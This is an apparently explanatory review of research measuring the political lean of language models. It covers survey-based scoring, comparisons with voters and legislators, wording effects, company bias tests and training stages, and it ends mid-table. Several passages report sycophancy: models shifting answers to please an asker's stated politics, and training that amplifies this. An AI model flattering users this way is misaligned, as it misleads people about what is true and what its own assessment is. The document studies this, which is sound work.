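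Optimization can continue after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses best-of-N, in which the model writes several answers and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. If a model is equally likely to write an answer of kind A or kind B and writes four answers, at least one will be an A about 94% of the time. If every A scores higher than every B, the user will see an A that often, whether 51% or 80% of raters preferred A.

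A rule that raters prefer answers giving both sides may override their politics. If 90% of the liberals and 90% of the conservatives follow it, the panel's political mix makes no difference to the rate of compliance, and strong optimization makes the model follow the rule nearly every time. A majority among the raters can still become a stronger majority in the model on choices that the rule leaves open, such as which side comes first.

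## Whose survey answers do language models resemble?

Researchers usually find out whose views a model expresses by giving it the same opinion polls that people take. OpenAI's early assistants answered most like liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes, and newer models from many companies answer more like Democrats than like Republicans. The resemblance varies a lot by issue, though, and is weaker when researchers compare models with politicians instead of voters.

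### Giving a model an opinion poll

Much of this research follows the method of *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. Pew recruits people by writing to randomly chosen addresses and tries to include households without internet access, so its respondents should be much more representative of the public than the people on MTurk or Prolific.

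Pew records each respondent's background, so Santurkar and colleagues could work out how 60 groups had answered each question. The groups are based on 12 traits, including age, income, religion, party and ideology, and they overlap. A retired Baptist in Georgia, for example, might count among people over 65, Protestants, Southerners and conservatives.

The questions extend well beyond party politics, to topics such as personal debt and driverless cars, but some topics get far more questions than others. There are 155 on attitudes to gender and 73 on guns, but only 19 on immigration, 12 on religion and four on abortion. A model's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how it answers questions about abortion.

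Santurkar and colleagues report giving the questions to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, though they list only eight. Each prompt ended with the word "Answer:", and the researchers measured the probability that the model would continue with A, B, C or D. They ignored all other continuations, set aside the option to refuse, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. The answer letters received at least 30% of the probability on average, so for some models the researchers may have discarded more than half of the probability.

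### Scoring one question

One Pew question asks how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence. The options are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". In the paper's example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, prompted to answer as a Democrat, gave these options log probabilities of −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. These correspond to probabilities of 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers very close to zero. After rescaling, the model's answers are 55% "a great deal" and 45% "a fair amount".

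Suppose Democrats split 60, 25, 10 and 5% across the four options and Republicans split 10, 25, 40 and 25%. If the public is half Democrats and half Republicans, it splits 35, 25, 25 and 15%.

The *representativeness score* is based on the *Wasserstein distance*, the least work needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving all the answers by one place counts as 1, and moving half of them by one place counts as 0.5. The distance therefore depends on the order of the options. If everybody in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that always picks "not at all", whereas a measure that only counted mismatches would treat both models as equally wrong.

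With ordered options, the distance is the sum of the gaps between running totals:

- "A great deal" has 55% of the model's answers and 35% of the public's, a gap of 0.20.
- The top two options together have 100% and 60%, a gap of 0.40.
- The top three have 100% and 85%, a gap of 0.15.

The distance is 0.75. The largest possible distance with four options is 3, from moving every answer from one end to the other, so:

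score = 1 − 0.75 / 3 = 0.75

The score is the average of 1 − W / (N − 1) over all the questions in a survey, where W is the distance and N is the number of options. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The table gives scores on the gun question for the model in the example and for two imaginary ones.

| Model's answers | Score with public | Score with Democrats | Score with Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
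| 55% "a great deal", 45% "a fair amount" | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 100% "a great deal" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 25% for each option | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The model in the last row answers at random, yet it has the best score with the public. It also seems closer to Republicans than to Democrats because the Republicans in this example are more divided. The model in the middle row matches Democrats less well than the model in the top row because it always gives the Democrats' most common answer. Both effects matter for interpreting the real results.

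### Which Americans the early models resembled

None of the models' answers matched the American public's well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other.

The base models from OpenAI and AI21 gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. They also matched people without a religion better than they matched most religious groups. AI21's instruction-tuned model, however, still answered much like a base model.

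Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's models shared traits, such as a college degree, with the contractors in the InstructGPT survey. They warned against concluding that their method had detected the raters' influence, because OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for its commercial models.

All the models poorly matched the answers of people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. The base models had this problem before any rater was involved, so the near absence of old people among OpenAI's surveyed contractors can't be the whole explanation.

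Which group the models most resembled also depended on the subject. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives, even though they were closest to liberals overall. There were only 12 questions on religion, so a few unusual answers could have produced this result.

Santurkar and colleagues asked the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Hindus. Most models' answers moved slightly closer to the group's, but by a similar amount for each group, so the models still matched the groups they had matched badly before less well than the others.

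### Near-certain answers

On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option. For example, it gave more than 99% to approving of Joe Biden's performance as president. Groups of real people, even Democrats, are rarely that united.

To find out where these answers came from, Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each ideological group's answers on contentious topics until nearly everyone in the group gave its most common answer. The model's answers converged on the exaggerated views of liberals and moderates, a result the researchers called close to a caricature.

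Whether such a model "resembles Democrats" depends on whether it is compared with their most common answer or with the full distribution of their answers. In the gun example, a model that always answers "a great deal" matches the most common Democratic answer, but scores only 0.80 against the full distribution because 40% of Democrats chose something else. A study that records only a model's most likely answer would miss this difference. Strong optimization would probably produce such uniform answers, since it turns a modest majority into near-certainty.

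Later research has found something similar in other models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews studies in which people's answers varied more than models' did, particularly those of instruction-tuned models. According to *Population Fidelity* (2026), models can come close to a population's average answer but miss the range of people's positions and how these relate to their backgrounds. It also describes research in which the groups that models favoured varied arbitrarily by model and topic.

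### Evenly spread answers

The base models' apparent resemblance to low-income moderates may not reflect their opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. About half of Americans answer "male" when asked their sex, and nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but the base models spread their answers about equally widely on both questions. Many also favoured whichever option was labelled A.

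When the researchers shuffled the options and averaged the results, the base models' answers were close to an even split. Such a model, like the random model in the table, will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern with the Pew questions. The base models had seemed to resemble low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and these were the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. People over 65 and widowed people were the furthest from an even split.

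This explanation fits text-davinci-003 less well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found fairly even answers from many instruction-tuned models, but averaging over shuffled options can create evenness by itself. If a model assigns 99% probability to option A, whatever A stands for, its averaged answers will look evenly split once each answer has been listed first equally often. Santurkar and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the options in a different order, and OpenAI's models still came closest to largely the same groups, which would be unlikely if the models were answering at random.

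### Comparing models with politicians and voters

OpenAI has since replaced the models in the 2023 study. In the 2026 update of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues cover much newer models, including GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4. They asked 43 models to vote on bills as a member of Congress, decide cases as a Supreme Court justice and answer a political survey as an American voter. They recorded the option each model chose, not the probability it gave each option, and then used statistical methods to place models and people who answered alike near each other on a scale.

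| Comparison group | What the models answered | Where the models landed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress since 2007 | 1,221 bills | Across most of the gap between the parties |
| 16 Supreme Court justices since 2006 | 1,749 cases | Left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, with some near the centre |
| 60,000 voters in 2022 | 46 policy questions | All on the Democratic side |

On the voters' scale, the average strong Democrat scored about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.2. GPT-4o and a few other models scored considerably further left than the average strong Democrat. The most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, scored close to the average weak Democrat.

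The results differ partly because a model's position depends on the people it is compared with. Members of Congress usually vote with their party, so they form two clusters with a wide gap between them. A model that sided with Democrats on 70% of the votes that split the parties would be more moderate than almost anyone in Congress, but it could still be to the left of most voters, because many voters hold a mix of liberal and conservative views.

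The questions differ too. A survey question about banning assault rifles has obvious liberal and conservative answers, but the description of a bill or a court case often doesn't. A model may in effect be guessing, and random votes would place it somewhere in the middle. The court results fit this explanation well. Aldahoul and colleagues report a typical variance of 0.99 in which side the models took, where 1 is an even split. That is a split of about 55 to 45. For bills the variance was 0.66, or about 80 to 20, so guessing is a weaker explanation there, although the researchers describe this split as roughly even too.

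The models' order also changed with the kind of question. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative on bills and among the most liberal on the voters' questions, while Phi 3.5 MoE did the opposite. A change of scale alone would have kept the models in the same order. A statement that one model is "to the right of" another therefore needs to specify the kind of question.

For bills, Aldahoul and colleagues also report a second scale, which they link to civil rights, and conclude that most models are more liberal on it than most Democrats in Congress. This result is hard to rely on because they are inconsistent about which end of the scale is liberal.

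The comparison with voters is the most useful for thinking about panels, because the concern is that raters shift models' opinions away from the public's, not Congress's. The survey questions are also closer to what people might ask a chatbot.

### Differences between issues

A model's position varies widely between issues, which its average doesn't show. The next table gives scores from the 2022 voter survey, where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. A negative score means the model was further left than the average strong Democrat.

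| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | GPT 5.4 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Grok 4 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.46 |
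| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 0.84 |

The models were most alike on healthcare, where 32 of the 39 models with usable results had the same score. They differed much more on guns. GPT-4o was level with strong Democrats, GPT 5.4 matched the median voter, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4 were slightly to the right of strong Republicans. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican.

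Any single number in the table is weak evidence. The survey's 46 questions cover eight areas, so each score rests on about six answers, and changing one of them can move a model a long way. When Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the exercise with questions from the 2024 survey, Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score on abortion fell from 0.70 to −0.21, which moved it from well to the right of the median voter to the left of strong Democrats. The leftward tilt on healthcare and spending is more convincing because many models share it.

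Aldahoul and colleagues argue that models are moderate because they combine strong liberal positions with strong conservative ones, as many voters do. Their measure of consistency only partly supports this. They coded each of the 46 answers as liberal or conservative and calculated how mixed each set of answers was. The average was 0.60 for models, 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.79 for the median voter. A liberal-leaning model at 0.60 gives the conservative answer to eight or nine of the 46 questions, while a liberal-leaning voter at 0.79 gives it to 12 or 13. By this measure, the typical model is about as consistent as a committed Democrat, with a few exceptions that vary from model to model.

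### Reward models that match the South

Yang's study of reward models seems to contradict the usual finding that language models most resemble liberal graduates. The seven models in that study best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Yang used 493 of the OpinionQA questions and the same distance measure, so the choice of survey can't explain much of the difference.

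The makeup of the groups explains part of the contradiction. The reward models also ranked people with incomes below $30,000 highly and people with more extreme political views poorly, which is close to the pattern that Santurkar and colleagues found for base models. This pattern isn't evidence that the reward models are conservative, because less educated people in the South include many Black Democrats as well as many White Republicans.

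The regional and educational results are also less consistent across models than the income and party results. Yang checked whether the seven models put groups in the same order, where a correlation of 1 would mean complete agreement. The correlation was 0.91 for income and 0.83 for party, but only 0.45 for region and 0.42 for education, so the low-income result is more consistent than the Southern one.

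Another possible explanation is how Yang turned rewards into shares. Yang used the same exponential formula that reward models use to predict raters' choices, so the size of the gaps between rewards strongly affects the shares. In the gun example, suppose one reward model gives the four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a second gives them 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

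| Rewards | Shares | Score with Democrats | Score with Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 29%, 26%, 24%, 21% | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Both reward models rank the answers in the same order, but one seems to match Democrats and the other Republicans. Small gaps between rewards spread the shares evenly across the answers, which makes a model look more like groups whose members are divided. Low-income Americans are one such group, so this could explain at least part of Yang's result. Checking this would require the original rewards.

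The usual finding also comes from tests of models that answer users (Santurkar and colleagues; Aldahoul and colleagues), while Yang tested reward models, which score answers during training. Yang ran these models in 2024, and they had at most 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At least one, Starling, came from a project that used feedback from AI instead of people. Yang's models may have little in common with the reward models that OpenAI or Anthropic uses internally, so the study is weak evidence that commercial raters push assistants towards the views of Southerners.

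### Outside the United States

Democrats and Republicans can both be far from public opinion in other countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 questions from two international surveys, and tested an Anthropic model on it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America.

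The model gave near-certain answers here too. One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model was closer to Americans than to Russians, but far from both.

Asking the model to answer as a Russian made some answers less accurate. About 31% of Russians consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, almost the same share as in the United States. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model assigned that option a probability of 74% and added an explanation about traditional family values. The response was closer to a stereotype of Russians than to their actual survey answers, as was the case with text-davinci-003's version of a Democrat.

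*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. It compared their answers to 144 questions from the World Values Survey with those of people in 66 countries and regions, using the same score as Santurkar and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 with the United States, 0.89 with Chile and 0.79 with both Egypt and Myanmar. Its answers weren't especially close to those of people in China, although a Chinese company trained it.

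Liu and colleagues used the average of all countries' answers as a baseline, because that average would also match some countries better than others. DeepSeek-R1 matched Americans about as well as the baseline did, and matched some other rich countries better. It did worse than the baseline for most countries, including Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. It also did worse for Chile, despite its high score there, because Chileans' answers are close to the international average.

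Liu and colleagues asked each model to state the percentage for every option, after showing it five examples of answers in that form, instead of reading off its probabilities. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes these as the two main ways of getting a spread of opinions from a model, and they may measure different things. A model asked for percentages can draw on what it has learned about how people answer surveys, even if it would give the same answer every time when asked for its own view. The examples also show it that answers should be spread out. The high scores may therefore reflect a model's knowledge of public opinion more than the opinions a user would get from it.

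The two international studies got different results when the questions were translated. Translating them into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make Anthropic's 2023 model answer more like people who speak those languages. But Liu and colleagues found that using the local language improved the match in more than 82% of the cases they tested. GPT-5's score with China, for instance, rose from 0.83 in English to 0.86 in Chinese. The results may differ because the newer models learned from more text in languages other than English, or because the studies used different methods.

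## Do survey answers show what a model says to its users?

Survey answers show the general direction of a model's political lean, but they are a poor guide to what it tells users. People usually ask a chatbot for an explanation, an essay or advice rather than asking it to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". A model that picks a side in a survey may give a balanced reply to the same question in conversation.

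### Forcing a model to choose

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues examined this question using the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The quiz offers four answers to each statement, none of them neutral, and places people on one scale from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. Of the 12 earlier papers that had given the quiz to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

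When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, the ten models they tested often didn't pick an answer. Five never or almost never picked one, and the most compliant model chose an option for only 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't count as valid answers, 63% gave arguments for both sides and only 6% were refusals. A researcher who forces a choice may therefore be discarding the reply a user would get.

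Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, its answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 statements. The wording affected how far left GPT-3.5 and the other model in this test, Mistral 7B, seemed, but the overall position of both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart.

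Röttger and colleagues then asked both models to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, and most of the switches on economic statements were to the right. But every switch was from agreeing to disagreeing. The models may have switched less because of politics than because they tend to agree with statements that come with a list of options. A model that loses this tendency in free text will seem to move right if the statements it had agreed with were mostly left-wing.

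### Rewording the questions for newer models

Röttger and colleagues tested models from 2023, and newer ones seem steadier. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded 92 questions from their voter surveys and measured how often each model's answers stayed the same. They used *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model supports half the proposals under both wordings, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.7 means 85% of its answers stayed the same. The original prompt told the model to pretend to be an American voter. Average kappa was 0.77 when the researchers reworded that instruction, 0.72 when they dropped it, and 0.62 when they asked the model to answer "as an LLM" (a large language model).

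These averages cover only the 33 models that took a side on at least half the questions under every wording, which excludes all five Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave usable answers to 77% of the questions when playing a voter under the reworded instructions, but only 15% when answering as an LLM. GPT 5.4 kept taking sides, but its kappa fell from 0.80 to 0.55. The role therefore affects some models' answers considerably, even if the average is fairly stable.

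Other researchers report different effects of wording, but their findings are compatible, because a rewording can shift every model's score without much changing the models' order. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that wording, language and answer format all changed the measured positions of eight models. Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that in Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues' *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing less than 2%. Aldahoul and colleagues asked for a short answer in all their wordings, so their checks don't address the objection that users get longer replies.

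### Who is asking, and about what

A model's answers also depend on what it is told about the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

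Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models show *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, and that the models take an anonymous asker for a liberal academic. When asked which answer the asker wanted, the models chose the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that such reports may not reveal what drives a model's answers. A model could also lean left by default and still adapt to its users, or it might treat a user's introduction as a Republican as a request to answer like one. In any case, a user who mentions being a Republican may get very different answers from those in a published survey.

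Barmettler found that a model's score on a political questionnaire didn't predict its votes on real Swiss referendums. On the questionnaire, which helps Swiss voters choose candidates, 66 models leaned left. Eight leading models then voted on 48 referendums after reading official summaries, and most agreed more often with centrist parties than with left-wing ones. Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral on 83%, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

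The lack of a correlation across only eight models is weak evidence. Some models may also have memorized the results, since GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome in 47 of the 48 votes. Centrist parties tend to be on the winning side in Swiss referendums, so memorizing the results would make a model look centrist.

### What readers notice

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 24 models 30 political questions, such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty. They showed the written answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 ordinary Americans, who compared them in pairs and made 180,126 judgments of the answers' slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

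Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven of the eight. This is good evidence that the lean isn't just a product of multiple-choice questions, because even Democrats, who might be expected to like left-leaning answers, noticed it.

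Hall concedes that readers may see a correct answer as slanted. A simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, so a developer can change what users read without retraining the model or replacing anyone on its panel.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of longer answers, but they used models to do the grading. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each written from five political angles, from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer for five faults:

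- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to engage without good reason

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Angry liberal prompts increased bias more than angry conservative prompts did. But the overall score doesn't show whether a model leans left or right, because amplifying either side counts as a fault.

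OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. In the real conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues used, 3.5% of the American ones were political. If the same share of ChatGPT's answers were political, up to about 0.3% of those political answers would show signs of bias by OpenAI's standard, which is still very few.

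Anthropic tested whether models help equally with opposing requests, such as essays for and against the same healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Claude, Grok and Llama models were tested with their system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. A model could help both sides equally and still lean left when a user asks an open question.

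The choice of grader mattered most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely noted that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs down. The two graders had the same instructions but applied different standards of fairness.

### Training models to treat both sides alike

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They asked models to argue for and against paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 graded the answers for *sentiment consistency*, which is whether the model describes both subjects with similar framing and scepticism, and *helpfulness consistency*, which is whether it gives direct, substantial answers. A model that hedges everything can score well on sentiment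 consistency but not on helpfulness consistency.

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to do better on both. For each topic used to train balanced framing, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer. It scored Qwen's answers from 1 (closer to the left-leaning sample) to 5 (closer to the right-leaning one), and a score of 3 earned the most reward. Unhelpful answers earned little or no reward, however balanced they were. On other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness. The last column gives results on Anthropic's public set of paired requests.

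| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 looks nearly even-handed on one measure, where it scores 90%, but quite biased on sentiment, where it scores 38%. The sentiment score is lower partly because the grader looks for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats for only one side. Some inconsistency is also accurate, because the paired subjects aren't equivalent. A fair historian would criticise Obama and Reagan differently because they did different things.

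The training needed only about 1,000 prompts and no human judgments of political lean, so it doesn't depend on the politics of a rater pool. But if the model that writes the sample answers produces a politically skewed set, the trained model learns a skewed idea of the political middle, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only single replies, mostly on American and other Western topics.

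### Questions that people really asked

Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations that American users had with ChatGPT and put the users' questions to five newer models. Three other models classified each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral. The table shows the majority classifications for the 883 conversations that all three of these models rated.

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
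|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT answers | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |

Every model gave liberal answers more often than conservative ones, but most answers were neutral. This lean is much weaker than the survey results suggest, but far greater than the 0.3% estimated from OpenAI's figure. That is partly because OpenAI was looking for faults, while these judges were looking for any lean. The judges also saw all six answers together and had to rank them, which may have made small differences seem political.

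The judges often disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.38. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral made both judges and models being judged, although the researchers describe the judges as coming from laboratories that hadn't made any of the models being judged. The questions also included 66 about alternative histories involving the Nazis, which aren't typical political questions but produced about a third of Grok's "conservative" answers.

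### Whether the lean changes anyone's mind

To see whether a model's lean influences users, Aldahoul and colleagues recruited 1,523 Americans through Prolific. Each participant considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers randomly assigned participants either to talk to a model for three minutes or to give their opinion straight away. They instructed some models to argue for one side. They chose others because their survey answers were unusually liberal or conservative, and instructed these only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

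Models told to argue a side moved people towards it by 10.6 percentage points more than models conversing naturally. The researchers detected no effect from natural conversation (an estimated −0.2 points). Those conversations ended on the side the model took in the survey 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

That doesn't rule out a small effect. The confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 1.17, where 1 means no effect. This is about 1.4 percentage points when converted at the same rate as the study's other results. Aldahoul and colleagues cite effects of 0.7 to 2.3 points for campaign advertisements, so a model conversing naturally could be about as persuasive as some advertisements. They also measured opinions immediately after one short conversation, while many people use the same assistant for months.

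By contrast, Potter and colleagues found in a 2024 study of 935 voters that brief conversations with models reduced stated support for Donald Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters, according to Phan and colleagues. The study concerned a candidate instead of policies, which may explain some of the difference.

### Which findings carry over to conversation

A modest leftward lean on American issues appears in models' ordinary prose as well as in their survey answers, and readers have noticed it. The ranking of models by political lean is less reliable. xAI's Grok models were on average the most conservative in Aldahoul and colleagues' survey comparison, but readers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning. The studies used different versions, so some of the discrepancy may reflect a real difference between those versions.

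More detailed claims rest on survey answers alone, including that OpenAI's early models resemble well-paid graduates and that many models are further left than strong Democrats on healthcare. None of the studies of written answers compared them with the views of people at different levels of income or education. People can look for signs of a panel's party politics in a model's conversations, but the evidence that the panel's education or income affected the model still comes from multiple-choice questions.

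## At which stage of training does the political lean appear?

Post-training usually strengthens a model's political lean. In some tests the lean first appears at this stage, while in others the base model already leans weakly in the same direction. Neither result shows that human raters caused the lean, because post-training involves much more than their judgments. Some developers now complete it without asking people to compare answers.

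Raters came under suspicion partly because Santurkar and colleagues noticed an overlap between the groups whose opinions OpenAI's models matched best and the contractors in the InstructGPT survey. They warned in a footnote that this overlap didn't identify the raters behind OpenAI's commercial models.

The models' closest groups were liberal, well educated and well paid, but education is the only one of these traits known to be common among the contractors, because they weren't asked about politics or income in the survey. Education is also common among the engineers who build models and, probably, among the people who write much of the web. AI21's instruction-tuned model further weakens the inference from this overlap, because it was also tuned with human feedback but still answered like a base model.

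### Rival explanations

A lean in a finished model could come from at least six sources other than its raters:

- **Training text.** The web pages, books and articles behind the base model may favour one side.
- **The base model.** The same post-training can have different effects on two base models.
- **Example answers.** A model may pick up opinions from the answers it learns to imitate, whoever or whatever wrote them.
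- **The rulebook.** Instructions about tone, harm or balance may happen to suit one side.
- **AI feedback.** When a model compares the answers, its own lean can enter the preference data.
- **The training method.** Some formulas enlarge a small majority more than others do.

Several of these can operate at once. Rewarding truthful answers could also produce a lean on questions where the facts fit one party's position better.

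### Before and after post-training

The most direct way to find the stage is to give the same survey to a base model and to its instruction-tuned version. Aldahoul and colleagues did this with three model families, using their American voter questions from 2022 and 2024. Each version answered every question ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most common answer.

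All three families moved left. The table shows how far they moved on the voters' scale, where about seven points separate the average strong Democrat from the average strong Republican.

| Model family | Leftward shift, 2022 questions | Leftward shift, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Before post-training, the models mostly scored near the centre. The exception was Llama, whose base model scored between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions, though not on the 2024 ones. After post-training, the models scored about −2.75 on the 2022 questions, close to the strong Democrats' average of −3.06.

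A score near the centre is hard to interpret in a base model. The three base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, at least as mixed as the median voter's. That could reflect moderate positions, or the answers could have had little to do with politics. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it chose whichever option came first on every question. The other three gave mostly the same answers when the order of the options changed, so they didn't share that habit. But a model that answered "support" to every proposal would also be consistent across both orders, and it would probably score near the centre if about half the proposals were liberal. Post-training might therefore have exposed a lean that the base models' survey answers couldn't show, as well as adding to that lean.

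*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) tested OLMo and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on seven political questions, before and after post-training. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most of the questions, but it reversed the direction of the models' bias on several, including stay-at-home parenting for both Llama models. Seven questions are too few to establish a general pattern, but these results are a reason not to assume that every model moves left on every issue.

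Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that training text isn't the main source of the partisan pattern, and attribute it to a stage that uses "human preference data". Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because it compares models before and after the whole of post-training. It therefore can't separate the effect of the raters' choices from the effects of the example answers, the rulebook or the training formula. It also doesn't establish that people made the choices in the preference data.

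### The politics of training text

The argument that the lean comes from training text is based on what that text contains. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data that developers had published for three models. They sampled documents, excluding collections of code and mathematics, and used two language models to label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

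| Data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
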